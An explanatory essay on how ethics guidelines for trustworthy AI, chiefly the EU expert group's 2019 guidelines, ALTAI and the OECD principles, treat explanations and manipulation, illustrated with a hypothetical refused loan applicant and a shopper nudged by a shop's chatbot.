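# Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI and what they require of explanations

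## Why guidelines began to ask AI systems to explain themselves

Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI are published statements of how organisations should build and use artificial intelligence. Governments, international bodies, companies and professional associations have issued several hundred of them, most since 2016. In these guidelines, trustworthy AI means AI that people have good reason to rely on because it meets stated conditions, usually including lawfulness, safety, fairness, transparency and accountability. Most guidelines call for some form of openness, and many also call for people to be able to learn why a system produced a particular result. Legislators have since turned some of these requests into legal duties.

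*Never trust, always verify* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) adopts a definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because you expect that party to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor it. People can trust a system that does not deserve it, or withhold trust from one that does. A good explanation should help them tell whether a system deserves their trust.

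### Why learned models are hard to understand

In older decision software, a programmer wrote the rules, such as "refuse anyone whose debts exceed half their income", and anyone with access to the program could read them. In machine learning, engineers supply examples, such as past loans and whether the borrowers repaid. A training procedure then adjusts a large set of numbers until the model's outputs fit the examples, without anyone writing down the resulting rule.

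The difficulty is greatest with neural networks, which consist of layers of small units that pass signals to each other. In *A Framework for Ethical AI at the United Nations*, a paper from the UN's technology office, Hogenhout (2021) points out that some networks have billions of units, and that it is hard to work out what the layers represent and why they function as they do. An engineer can print out every number in such a network and still be unable to explain why one person scored 54 and another 73, because a single number seldom means anything by itself. These models are commonly called black boxes because, as Tidjon and Khomh put it, they can predict accurately without providing a step-by-step explanation.

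Mentxaka, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) observe in *Trustworthy AI and Democracy* that opacity can be institutional or strategic as well as mathematical. A bank may keep a simple formula secret so that competitors cannot copy it. A benefits office may have bought its software from a contractor without ever learning how it works. Better tools for interpreting neural networks would not help in either case, because someone already knows how the system works and has to disclose it or be asked to.

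A hypothetical applicant asks a bank for a loan. The bank's software computes a score from his records, the score falls below the cut-off, and the bank refuses him without giving reasons. He cannot tell whether the software counted someone else's debts by mistake, relied on something the law forbids, or assessed his finances correctly. So he doesn't know whether there is an error to correct, what grounds he has to contest the decision, or what to change before he applies again. A job seeker rejected by screening software is in the same position, as is a family whose benefit stops. Hogenhout counts the unjust refusal of a loan or a job among the harms of AI that fails at its task. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, worried about the effect on institutions, because people who regard a system as beyond human understanding may also treat it as beyond human control and stop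 holding anyone responsible for it. Their examples include automated decisions about parole and creditworthiness.

### Transparency, interpretability, explainability, explicability

Writers on AI ethics often use these words loosely, but the applicant's case separates them.

Transparency means being open about an AI system, including that it is in use, what it is for, what data it uses and how its makers built it. A bank could publish all of this, and an applicant it turned down would still not know why.

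Interpretability is how well a person can understand a model's workings directly, without a separate explanation method. A loan officer can redo the sum on paper if the bank uses a formula with three terms, but not if it uses a large neural network.

Explainability is the ability to give people an understandable account of how a system works or why it produced a given output. An interpretable model provides this account with little extra work. A neural network requires an additional method that generates the account from outside the model.

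Explicability is a wider principle than explainability. Floridi and colleagues used the word to mean intelligibility combined with accountability, and in 2019 the European Commission's expert group used it to cover transparent processes, openness about what a system can do, and explainable decisions. A bank that followed the principle would tell applicants about the software, state what the score can and cannot predict, and give each applicant reasons for the decision.

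### Two ways to explain a decision

An explanation may cover the whole model or a single decision. Suppose the bank's model is a simple points system. Every applicant starts with 40 points. The model adds 1 point for each €1,000 of yearly income, subtracts 1.5 points for each €1,000 of debt and adds 2 points for each year in the current job. The bank lends to anyone with 60 or more points. These rules are a "global" explanation because they describe the whole model and apply to every customer.

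The applicant earns €30,000, owes €12,000 and has spent one year in his job, so his score is 40 + 30 − 18 + 2 = 54. An explanation of his decision alone (a "local" one) has to account for that 54. A feature attribution does so by scoring how much each input contributed to the output, usually against some point of comparison. Here the comparison is an average applicant, whose score is 73:

| Input | This applicant | Average applicant | Contribution to the difference |
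|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | €30,000 | €35,000 | −5 points |
| Debt | €12,000 | €8,000 | −6 points |
| Time in current job | 1 year | 5 years | −8 points |

The contributions add up to −19, the whole gap between 73 and 54. By this measure, his short time in the job counted against him most. But the ranking depends on which customer he is compared with. If that customer has the same income and has also been in the job a year, but has only €8,000 of debt, then debt accounts for the entire difference.

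A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. For this applicant, one would be, "With debts of €8,000 instead of €12,000, you would have received the loan." His score would then have been 40 + 30 − 12 + 2 = 60. An income of €36,000 or four years in the job would also have brought him to exactly 60, so the bank chooses which of three true statements to send. A counterfactual gives the applicant something to aim at but tells him little about the model.

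If the bank used a neural network instead of the formula, it would have no list of points to read from. Explanation software would typically feed the network altered versions of the application, record how the score changes, and estimate the contributions from those changes. The estimate may not be faithful, meaning that it may not correctly reflect the process that produced the output. Even a faithful estimate describes only the model. Mentxaka and colleagues stress that neither attributions nor hypothetical changes to the inputs establish, by themselves, what would happen if an institution changed its policy. For example, the applicant's counterfactual is not evidence that the bank would lend more fairly if it ignored debt.

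### A shopper with too many reasons

Unlike the applicant, who gets no reasons, a second hypothetical person gets plenty. She chats with a shop's AI assistant, which has built a profile of her from months of earlier conversations. The profile shows that she worries about her health and buys most readily late at night, after a bad day. At one in the morning, the assistant recommends a €300 sleep tracker, citing its good reviews, thirty-day return period and usefulness to people who wake often. All of that is true, and she buys the tracker. But she is not told that the system chose that hour and emphasized her health because such messages, sent to people in her state, produce sales.

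Persuasion influences a person by offering reasons she can weigh for herself. The chatbot would have been persuading the shopper if it had given her the same facts at noon, in answer to her question about sleep trackers. Deception causes a false belief, as it would if the chatbot had claimed that only two trackers were left while the warehouse held thousands. Manipulation influences a person by bypassing her reasoning or exploiting weaknesses in it instead of giving her reasons, and it need not involve a false statement. The shopper bought because she was tired and worried, and the reasons she was given disguised this. One rough test is whether she would still have bought the tracker if she had known how the shop arranged the sale.

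Hogenhout also lists deception and manipulation as separate problems. The paper's examples of deception are fake audio and video, including a chief executive's cloned voice that thieves used to get employees to transfer money. Its example of manipulation is the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a firm used people's Facebook data to target them with political content.

Manipulation harms autonomy, a person's ability to form their own views and make informed choices. Floridi and colleagues feared that constant nudging by predictive systems would weaken this ability even if nobody intended it. They made an exception for nudges that people choose for themselves, as when someone sets an alarm clock. The applicant's autonomy suffers in a different way. Hogenhout writes that people may feel helpless when an institution hands a decision to a machine they can neither see into nor contest.

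A duty to explain would therefore give the applicant what he lacks. The shopper could receive a fluent explanation with every recommendation and be no better off, unless it covered how the shop uses her profile. She may need a rule against the practice itself.

### What force a guideline has

Whether either of them can enforce the promise depends on the kind of text that contains it. Most AI ethics guidelines are soft law, meaning published norms that no court enforces directly. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these from binding regulation, which contains mandatory requirements and prohibitions. If the bank has only endorsed a set of principles, the applicant can do little more than embarrass it by quoting them.

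A standard is a detailed specification that a technical body publishes so that different organisations do something the same way. Firms usually adopt standards by choice, although a contract or a law can make one compulsory. A statute is a law that a legislature passes and that courts and regulators enforce, so a statutory right to reasons would let the applicant complain to an authority with power over the bank. A treaty is an agreement between states that binds those that join it, and it usually affects a bank or a shop only through their national law. Soft law can still influence all three, because the people who draft them often borrow from it.

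### How guidelines multiplied

The best-known survey of the early guidelines is by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*. They describe a period of public anxiety about lost jobs, malicious use, biased decisions and systems for which nobody was accountable. Governments and international organisations responded by appointing expert committees, and companies, including Google and SAP in 2018, wrote their own principles. Some critics suspected the companies of using ethics to avoid regulation.

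No index of such documents existed, so the researchers built their collection in stages. They started from four web pages that linked to AI principles, ran six keyword searches on Google and screened up to 200 results for each, and then followed references from one document to the next. They kept adding new releases until 23 April 2019. They included a text if an institution had issued it, its title or description referred to AI or a related notion, it expressed a moral preference for some course of action, and it was in English, German, French, Italian or Greek. This yielded 84 documents, 88% of them released after 2016. Companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for 34, and no African or South American country was represented individually.

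One researcher then tagged the relevant passages by hand, and two sorted the tags into eleven ethical themes. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 of the 84 documents (87%). Freedom and autonomy appeared in 34 (40%).

The 87% figure shows that nearly all the documents called for openness, but not how many would have required giving the applicant reasons. Jobin and colleagues counted explainability, interpretability, explicability, disclosure and "communication" as transparency, so a company that promised only to tell customers when they were talking to a bot would be included. The documents also differed over what organisations should disclose. Some listed source code, and others listed the use of data, the limitations of a system or who is responsible for it. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mostly favoured audits, while the proposals for technical solutions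 came largely from the private sector.

In 2020, Jessica Fjeld and colleagues published a smaller survey of 36 documents from many kinds of institution, leaving out texts on neighbouring fields such as data science and robotics. They grouped the contents into broad themes. According to the summary by Corrêa and colleagues, transparency and explainability appeared in 94% of the documents. Autonomy was not among the eight leading themes. The nearest was human control of technology, at 69%, which differs from autonomy because a shop could have an employee supervise its chatbot and still exploit shoppers.

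Both surveys record what institutions were writing at the end of the 2010s, before much of the binding law existed. Later, larger counts point in a similar direction. *Mapping AI Ethics* (2024), in which Gornet, Delarue and colleagues analysed 436 English-language documents by computer, reports forms of the word "explain" in 67.4% of them. Only about 4% contained the technical terms XAI (short for explainable AI), LIME or SHAP (two widely used feature-attribution methods). Very few of the writers who asked for explanations therefore discussed how to produce them.

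Early guidelines gave autonomy less attention than transparency. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) tabulates the principles that eight reviews of the field found in common. All eight lists include transparency or explicability, but only three include autonomy. When early guidelines did mention freedom and autonomy, the terms often referred to things that had little to do with the shopper's problem, such as free expression, consent to data collection or the choice of a preferred platform. Jobin and colleagues cite only one document for freedom from manipulation, the 2019 guidelines of the European Commission's expert group.

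## The European expert group's guidelines of 2019

The European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018 and asked it for ethics guidelines and recommendations on policy and investment. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, describes its creation in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* as part of the Commission's AI strategy and a response to growing ethical questions. The group had 52 members. Loi (2019), in *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, counted 24 from business, 17 from universities, 5 from civil society and 6 others. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, published Loi's comments, which also mention complaints that the members had too little time and worked in 14 parallel subgroups.

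The High-Level Expert Group on AI released its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) for public comment on 18 December 2018. The consultation closed on 1 February 2019. It drew more than 500 comments, according to the Commission's announcement, which TALP (2019), a research centre in Barcelona, reposted. The final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* followed on 8 April 2019. Both versions are soft law.

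### From the draft to the final text

| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Components of trustworthy AI | Ethical purpose; technical robustness | Lawful; ethical; robust |
| Principles | Beneficence; non-maleficence; autonomy; justice; explicability | Respect for human autonomy; prevention of harm; fairness; explicability |
| Requirements | Accountability; data governance; design for all; governance of AI autonomy; non-discrimination; respect for human autonomy; respect for privacy; robustness; safety; transparency | Accountability; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; human agency and oversight; privacy and data governance; societal and environmental well-being; technical robustness and safety; transparency |

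The three levels run from the abstract to the practical. The components define the goal, the principles set out ethical obligations, and the requirements list what organisations should work on. In the final text, "lawful" means complying with the laws that already apply to a system. The group gave guidance only on the other two components.

The draft's five principles come from *AI4People*. Floridi and colleagues had collected 47 principles from six earlier documents and found that most of them fitted under the four that medical ethicists use: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (doing no harm), autonomy and justice. They added explicability because the other four depend on it. People have to understand what a system does before they can judge whether it helps or harms them, or decide which choices to hand over to it. Floridi and three co-authors, Raja Chatila, Virginia Dignum and Francesca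 Rossi, were also members of the expert group. The group dropped beneficence as a principle from the final text, though the requirement of societal and environmental well-being partly covers it.

The members also merged several requirements. The draft listed respect for human autonomy and human oversight of AI separately. The final text puts both under one heading, although oversight alone does not protect autonomy.

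### What explicability demands

The group defined explicability in a single paragraph. Under this definition, organisations should be open about their processes and systems and make decisions explainable, "to the extent possible", to the people directly and indirectly affected. The group reasoned that nobody can properly contest a decision without this information.

This is a promising start for the loan applicant, who is directly affected and wants to contest the refusal. The group also said that developers should build the requirements into their systems, deployers such as the bank should make sure the systems they use meet them, and end-users and the wider public should be able to request that the requirements be met. But the applicant can only make a request, and the guidelines provide no authority he can complain to if the bank ignores it.

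The words "to the extent possible" weaken the promise further. The group accepted that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced an output or which combination of inputs contributed to it. For such black boxes, it proposed other measures, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. These included traceability (records of the data, model and steps behind a decision), auditability (arrangements that let someone examine the system) and openness about what the system can do.

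These substitutes would provide some of the information that an explanation would. Suppose the bank cannot say why its neural network gave the applicant 54 points. Its records could still show him that the network had used another man's debts by mistake. An auditor could feed the network thousands of test applications and show a regulator that it scored foreign-born applicants lower than others with the same finances. But the applicant still wouldn't know what to change before he applied again.

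Loi doubted that black boxes could offer even this much. The group's draft had described transparency as the ability to describe, inspect and reproduce how a system makes decisions. Loi argued that if every system had to be traceable and auditable, much of current AI development would be a dead end, which neither companies nor public bodies were likely to accept. How strong this objection is depends on what "traceable" means. A bank can log which version of a network processed which file and rerun the calculation, but it may still be unable to describe the network's workings in terms that anyone understands. Neural networks can meet the final text's requirements only because the measures it accepts in place of an explanation require logs and access, not that understanding.

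The paragraph lets the organisation judge what is possible and contains no test of whether an explanation is faithful. Feature-attribution software will return a list of contributions for almost any model, so a bank could claim to have explained a decision even if the contributions are poorly estimated.

Finally, the need for explicability depends on the context and grows with the severity of the consequences if the output is wrong. In a footnote, the group contrasted inaccurate shopping recommendations, which raise little ethical concern, with systems that assess whether a convicted person should get parole. The contrast is broadly sensible, because a bad parole assessment can keep someone in prison, while a bad recommendation wastes a little money.

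But the scale measures only the harm that comes from error. The recommendation that the tired shopper received at one in the morning contained no error, since the tracker did suit people who sleep badly. The shop harmed her through the way it used an accurate profile. Her case therefore ranks lowest on the group's scale, next to the example the group chose as harmless.

### A suitable explanation

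The transparency requirement turns the principle into three tasks, including traceability and communication. For traceability, organisations should document their data, algorithms and resulting decisions, which helps them find out why a decision was wrong. For communication, they should tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, offer a human alternative where fundamental rights call for one, and disclose the system's accuracy and limits.

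Under the guidelines, explainability covers both an AI system's technical process and the human decisions around it, such as where to use the system. Whenever a system significantly affects people's lives, it should be possible to demand a "suitable explanation" of how it reaches decisions. The explanation should be timely and "adapted to the expertise of the stakeholder concerned", such as a layperson, a regulator or a researcher.

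In the loan case, a timely explanation would reach the applicant while he could still challenge the refusal. He is a layperson, so he might get the sentence about reducing his debts to €8,000. A regulator would need the scoring rules and error rates for different groups of customers, and a researcher might want the model itself.

Sovrano, Vitali and Palmirani (2021) argue in *Modelling GDPR-Compliant Explanations for Trustworthy AI* that a single document could hardly serve everyone who needs an explanation. They regard the transparency requirement as inspired by the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, and identify three types of explanation that people need. A causal explanation covers how the system arrived at the result, a justificatory one why the result is right or permitted, and a descriptive one what the system is and what it may do to people. Most tools supply only the causal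 type. A short standard explanation will also omit what some readers want, while a complete one may run to hundreds of pages and make it hard to find.

Their remedy is to let readers assemble the explanation themselves. In their notation, D is the material to be explained, E<sub>t</sub> is the explanation so far and i<sub>t</sub> is the reader's next move, such as opening a definition. A process p combines these three into a fuller explanation, p(D, E<sub>t</sub>, i<sub>t</sub>) = E<sub>t+1</sub>. The reader repeats this step until satisfied.

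Their example is an Italian father, Giulio, who asks to delete the WhatsApp account of his 14-year-old son, Marco, but an automated system rejects his request. EU law sets 16 as the age at which a child can consent to an online service without a parent, but lets countries lower it, and Italy chose 14. Giulio could follow the chain of rules, check the age the system had on file for Marco, or look up the Italian decree.

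This works because people wrote down the rules that the system applies. Sovrano and colleagues count data and processes as explainable only if they have a clear symbolic representation, which a large neural network lacks. They also considered having a second AI write an explanation for each reader, but rejected the idea because somebody would then have to explain the second AI. Their model therefore shows how to adapt an explanation to its reader once an account of the decision exists, but it doesn't solve the harder problem of getting that account from a black-box system.

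### Manipulation, deception and herding

Other parts of the guidelines cover manipulation. Under the principle of respect for human autonomy, the group wrote that AI systems should not "unjustifiably subordinate, coerce, deceive, manipulate, condition or herd humans". Under fairness, it added that the use of AI should never lead to people being deceived or unjustifiably limited in their freedom of choice. In discussing fundamental rights, it also mentioned deception, unfair manipulation and threats to mental autonomy.

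The guidelines discuss manipulation most fully under the requirement of human agency and oversight. They warn that organisations can use AI to influence behaviour in ways that are difficult to detect, because they may exploit sub-conscious processes. They list unfair manipulation, deception, herding and conditioning as threats to individual autonomy. Herding presumably means steering people as a crowd, and conditioning building habits through repeated rewards, but the group defined neither. The guidelines also offer no test for when manipulation is "unfair", so a shop can claim that its own kind is fair.

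The group never made explanation the remedy for manipulation. It came close in the passage on human agency, where it said that users should have the knowledge and tools to understand AI systems and, where possible, to challenge them. A few sentences later it warned about hidden influence. It then turned to the right not to be subject to a purely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, without recommending that organisations disclose such influence. That right might help the loan applicant, but it does not help the shopper, because the chatbot made no decision about her and she chose to buy the tracker herself.

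Two other passages are closer to the shopper's case. As part of explainability, the group wanted organisations to make available their reasons for deploying a system and the choices behind its design, which it called business model transparency. This passage concerns how a system shapes an organisation's own decisions and why the organisation uses it, so a shop could satisfy it with a line about "improving the customer experience". The shopper would learn what mattered to her only if the shop had to state that its assistant contacts customers when they are most likely to buy. In a discussion of covert AI, the group also noted that people who mistake a machine for a human may become attached to it or be influenced by it. The group's remedy is to tell them it is a machine, which the shopper already knew.

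The guidelines also contain no warning that an explanation can itself be manipulative. The paragraph on explicability opens with the claim that explicability is crucial for building and maintaining users' trust. But a soothing explanation of a bad system would also build trust, and the group did not require anyone to check whether explanations help people trust the right systems.

### Turning the requirements into questions

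The guidelines ended with a trial list of self-assessment questions for organisations. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) noted that the list was meant mainly for developers and deployers. The Commission tested it from June to December 2019. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020), and the group drew on fifty in-depth interviews with companies. The group published the revised list, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), on 17 July 2020. Organisations may pick the questions that suit them and add their own. The group's members do not guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements.

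ALTAI has only two questions under the heading of explainability. One is whether the organisation explained the system's decisions to users, and the other is whether it continuously surveys users to find out if they understand those decisions. The second improves on the guidelines by making users' understanding something to measure.

Both questions refer only to "users", although the group wrote in its introduction to them that organisations must, as far as possible, explain decisions to everyone directly or indirectly affected. Elsewhere in the list, the group calls affected people "subjects" and distinguishes them from users. The bank's loan officers are users, and the applicant is a subject. The bank could therefore answer yes to both questions by training its officers to read the score and surveying them every month, without telling the applicant anything.

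The sliding scale also changed slightly. In 2019 the need for an explanation depended on how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. In 2020 the group wrote of consequences "to human life". Read literally, that would leave out a refused loan, although the group may simply have meant effects on people's lives.

ALTAI addresses manipulation more directly than the guidelines do. One of its questions is whether the system risks creating attachment, stimulating addictive behaviour or manipulating users. An organisation that sees such a risk then has to say whether it took measures against it. Another question covers interference with people's decisions that is "unintended and undesirable", which would not include the shop's influence because it was intended. In its text on fairness, the group recognised that deliberately exploiting consumers' biases can cause harm, but the questions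 that follow deal with biased data, accessibility and consultation.

The list thus treats explanation and manipulation separately. No question under manipulation addresses whether users know how the system tries to influence them, and no question under explainability addresses whether an explanation pressures them.

Trainers still use the guidelines' seven requirements. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, built a course around them for researchers, engineers, ethics reviewers and policymakers. Participants read a case, find the problems using a short checklist, assign each problem to a requirement, and choose up to eight remedies from a long catalogue. By October 2026 they had tried the course in eleven settings with 432 participants, 277 of them engineering students in France, but they did not measure what anyone learned.

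Prégent and Grinbaum's checklist has three questions for each requirement. Its one question about explaining outputs applies to unsupervised and self-supervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in data that nobody has labelled. For supervised learning, in which people provide the right answers, the corresponding question is whether the project documented how it chose the people who labelled the data. A credit model that learns from past loans marked "repaid" or "not repaid" is supervised, so a reviewer who kept to the wording would never ask whether the bank could explain its refusals. Prégent and Grinbaum do tell participants to adapt and add to the questions, and they encourage group discussion because critics have long warned that checklists turn ethics into box-ticking.

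The checklist has no question about manipulation either. The catalogue of remedies goes well beyond the 2019 text, with fourteen entries on human autonomy and agency, most of them about manipulation. One is to define where legitimate influence ends and unacceptable manipulation begins in the particular setting, and to monitor conversations against that definition. Others are to frame outputs so that they encourage reflection, and to prevent personalisation that exploits a user's vulnerabilities. Another is to inform users when an output is intended to influence their decisions, which is the information the shop withheld. The guidelines do not make this link between disclosure and manipulation.

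In one exercise, participants review NeverAlone, a fictional AI companion for families that may make children emotionally dependent and that collects data on the whole household. They can choose only eight measures, so measures against manipulation compete with measures for privacy and safety. The remedies can also conflict with each other. To protect vulnerable users, the catalogue suggests identifying them by analysing their behaviour over many sessions, which is the method the shop used to find out when its customer would be easiest to persuade.

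### Is "trustworthy" the right word?

Loi began his comments on the draft by asking what "trustworthy" in its title adds to "reliable" or "ethical", and whether people are supposed to trust the machine, its makers or both. He also saw a tension between trust and transparency. Trusting someone partly means relying on them without checking, so few people who trust a system will want to inspect it. He concluded that the public's trust is well placed only if a smaller, more sceptical group has the skill and motivation to check on everyone's behalf.

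The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, was harsher in *Ethics washing made in Europe*, which the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* published the day the guidelines came out. He called trustworthy AI a marketing story invented by industry and argued that only people can be trustworthy, not machines.

The group's draft already included trust in the rules that govern AI and in the companies and public bodies behind it. The final text extends trustworthiness to all the people and processes involved in a system's life cycle. This answers the charge that the group confused machines with people, and it fits the case of the loan applicant, whose dispute is with the bank. It does not address Loi's worry about who will do the checking, because the group's own tool for checking is a questionnaire that organisations fill in about themselves.

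Metzinger also accused companies of "ethics washing", by which he meant encouraging debates about ethics to distract the public and to prevent or delay regulation. His evidence came from inside the group, where he and a colleague had spent months drawing up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state and, in principle, AI that people can no longer understand or control. According to Metzinger, industry representatives insisted on removing the phrase "red lines", and the final text speaks only of "critical concerns". He still considered the guidelines the best document of their kind in the world.

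The group wrote in its draft that the guidelines were neither a substitute for regulation nor meant to deter it. Later events partly support this. The European Commission states that the group's work largely inspired its White Paper of February 2020, which drew more than 1,215 responses. The EU's binding AI Act followed in 2024, with a right to explanations and a ban on some manipulative practices. The guidelines therefore did not prevent legislation, but these events do not show whether they delayed it. Nor do the events address the complaint that business diluted the text. The red line on AI that nobody understands would have been far stricter than the phrase "to the extent possible".

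### Is explicability the right demand?

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019), the philosopher Scott Robbins argued that the principle of explicability applies to the wrong thing. In his view, a decision needs an explanation because of the harm it may do, whether a person or a machine made it. Many uses of AI are harmless, and requiring explanations for all of them would lose the benefits for no gain.

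The group largely accepted this in the final guidelines. It tied the demand for explanations to the context and the consequences, which exempted the harmless cases Robbins had in mind.

The catch in Robbins's title is harder to answer. An explanation helps only if someone can judge whether its reasons are acceptable. If the bank's explanation is "you have been in your job for only a year", someone has to know whether time in a job is a proper ground for refusing a loan. But if people already know which considerations are proper, Robbins argued, they can write them into an ordinary program without machine learning. Requiring explicability would then make AI redundant wherever the requirement applied.

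Someone who can recognise a good reason often cannot state the whole rule in advance, though the argument assumes they can. A bank may know that income, debt and job history are proper grounds for a loan decision, and that ethnicity is not, without knowing how many points each year in a job should be worth. It can learn the weights from past loans and then check the reasons for the resulting decisions. Robbins's argument is stronger when a model finds a pattern that nobody expected, for example that people who apply at night repay less often. An explanation would reveal the pattern, but not whether using it was fair.

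### Does an explainable model have to be less accurate?

In its passage on explainability, the group warned that organisations may have to choose between explainability and accuracy, because improving one may reduce the other. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputed that assumption in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argued that simple models often perform as well as complicated ones when the data consist of meaningful items, such as age, income or past convictions, and analysts have prepared the data properly.

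Rudin's main example is close to the group's own example of parole. COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, and its maker keeps the formula secret. From data on defendants in Florida, Rudin and her colleagues derived a model with three rules. It predicts a new arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, or if the person has more than three earlier offences. Otherwise it predicts no new arrest. The model was about as accurate as COMPAS, and a defendant can check its prediction in a minute.

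Rudin also objected to explaining black boxes after the fact. A separate explanation cannot match the original model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and that person cannot tell. She proposed that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder alternative would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate an interpretable model would be.

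Her case is weaker for images, sound and free text, where neural networks clearly perform better and single inputs, such as the brightness of one pixel, mean little. An interpretable model can also take more skill and time to build, and a company earns less from a formula that anyone can copy. The group wrote only that the conflict "might" arise, and it wanted organisations to document and justify such trade-offs. But the guidelines do not oblige a bank to build a simple model, and without one it cannot show that such a model would be less accurate.

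One question in the 2019 trial list was whether the organisation had tried to use the simplest and most interpretable model possible for the task. ALTAI omits this question. Under ALTAI, a bank that chose a neural network has to say whether it explained the decisions to users, but not whether it needed a neural network.

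## The OECD principles and the UNESCO recommendation

The European expert group could publish its guidelines without any government's approval. Six weeks after it did, on 22 May 2019, the member governments of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries that coordinate economic policy, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In November 2021 the member governments of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a much longer one, the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

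The OECD principles and the UNESCO recommendation are both soft law. An OECD recommendation is a political commitment, and the OECD expects adhering countries to do their best to carry it out. UNESCO's members apply its recommendation "on a voluntary basis". The refused loan applicant could not sue his bank under either text, so their value to him depends on how governments and banks act on them.

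### From the OECD to the G20

More than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society prepared the OECD's text in four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the first countries to sign up: the OECD's 36 members at the time, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. The text has five principles and five recommendations to governments on matters such as research funding and skills. The principles address "AI actors", a term that includes the firm that develops a credit model and the bank that uses it. Principle 1.3, "Transparency and explainability", covers explanations.

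Within three weeks the principles also had the support of the G20 (2019), a forum of large economies that includes China, India and Russia. Its ministers annexed them to a statement at a meeting in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June. The ministers copied principle 1.3 word for word but described the annex as non-binding. They wrote that the G20 "supports" the five principles but only "takes note of" the recommendations to governments, a diplomatic phrase that acknowledges a text without endorsing it.

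### What changed in principle 1.3

The OECD revised its text in two steps. In November 2023 it adopted a new definition of an AI system, which added "content" to the possible outputs and so made clear that the text covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or sound. On 3 May 2024 it revised the principles themselves. In both versions, principle 1.3 opens by asking AI actors for "meaningful information" that suits the context and is "consistent with the state of art". The information should serve four purposes:

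| Purpose | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General understanding | Foster a general understanding of AI systems | The same, "including their capabilities and limitations" |
| Awareness | Make people aware that they are interacting with AI, including at work | Unchanged |
| Understanding a result | Enable affected people "to understand the outcome" | "Where feasible and useful", give "plain and easy-to-understand information" about the sources of data or input, factors, processes "and/or logic" behind a prediction, content, recommendation or decision, so that affected people can understand the output |
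| Challenging a result | Enable adversely affected people to challenge the outcome, using "plain and easy-to-understand information" about the factors and the logic behind a prediction, recommendation or decision | Provide information that lets adversely affected people challenge the output |

To follow the wording on capabilities and limitations, the bank would state, for example, that its score is unreliable for people with short credit histories. The word "content" covers chatbot answers, which the OECD's 2019 list of predictions, recommendations and decisions did not clearly include.

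In 2019 the OECD principles called for plain information only in the clause on challenging a decision, which covered people the decision had harmed, such as a refused loan applicant. A customer who got his loan and wondered how could expect help in understanding the outcome, but the OECD did not specify what kind. In 2024 the OECD moved the call for plain information to the clause on understanding, which covers everyone affected, but that clause now begins with "where feasible and useful".

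"Feasible" overlaps with the older words about the state of the art, since both excuse an organisation from doing what nobody knows how to do, but "feasible" can also excuse it from doing what is merely expensive. "Useful" is a new kind of limit, and the OECD does not specify who has to find the information useful or who decides. In practice, the organisation that holds the information will decide first. The bank might conclude that telling the applicant about his short time in the job would be no use, because he cannot change it before the house he wants is sold.

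A smaller change may matter as much. The 2019 text required information on the factors and the logic, but the 2024 text joins the items in its list with "and/or", so any one of them may be enough. A bank could argue that it satisfies the clause by telling an applicant "We used your application form and your credit record", which names only the sources of the data. The 2019 wording would have required it to tell him that his debts and his time in the job counted against him, and roughly how.

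The OECD also separated understanding a result from challenging it. The clause on challenges no longer describes the information the applicant should receive, so a careless bank might send him only the address of its complaints department. But "where feasible and useful" does not apply to this clause, and the bank meets it only if the applicant can challenge the result with what the bank sent him. A bank that cannot explain its neural network would still owe him something he could use, such as the data it held on him.

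Finally, "outcome" became "output". The output of the bank's model is the score of 54, while the outcome is the refusal, which also depends on the bank's choice to lend only at 60 or above. Read strictly, the new word would let the bank explain the score and leave out the cut-off. The OECD probably did not intend this, since its commentary on the revised principle still refers to outcomes. *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) describes both the change of word and the move of the plain information the wrong way round, as a comparison of the two official texts shows.

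### Weaker, or only more realistic?

Shortly before the revision, the OECD (2024) reported to its ministers on the principles' first five years. It found broad agreement that transparency and explainability matter, but found them complex to put into practice. It proposed "some clarifications" on what AI actors should tell the general public, people affected by a system and people harmed by one. In its discussion of principle 1.3, it did not argue that the 2019 demand had been too strict or propose making it conditional on feasibility.

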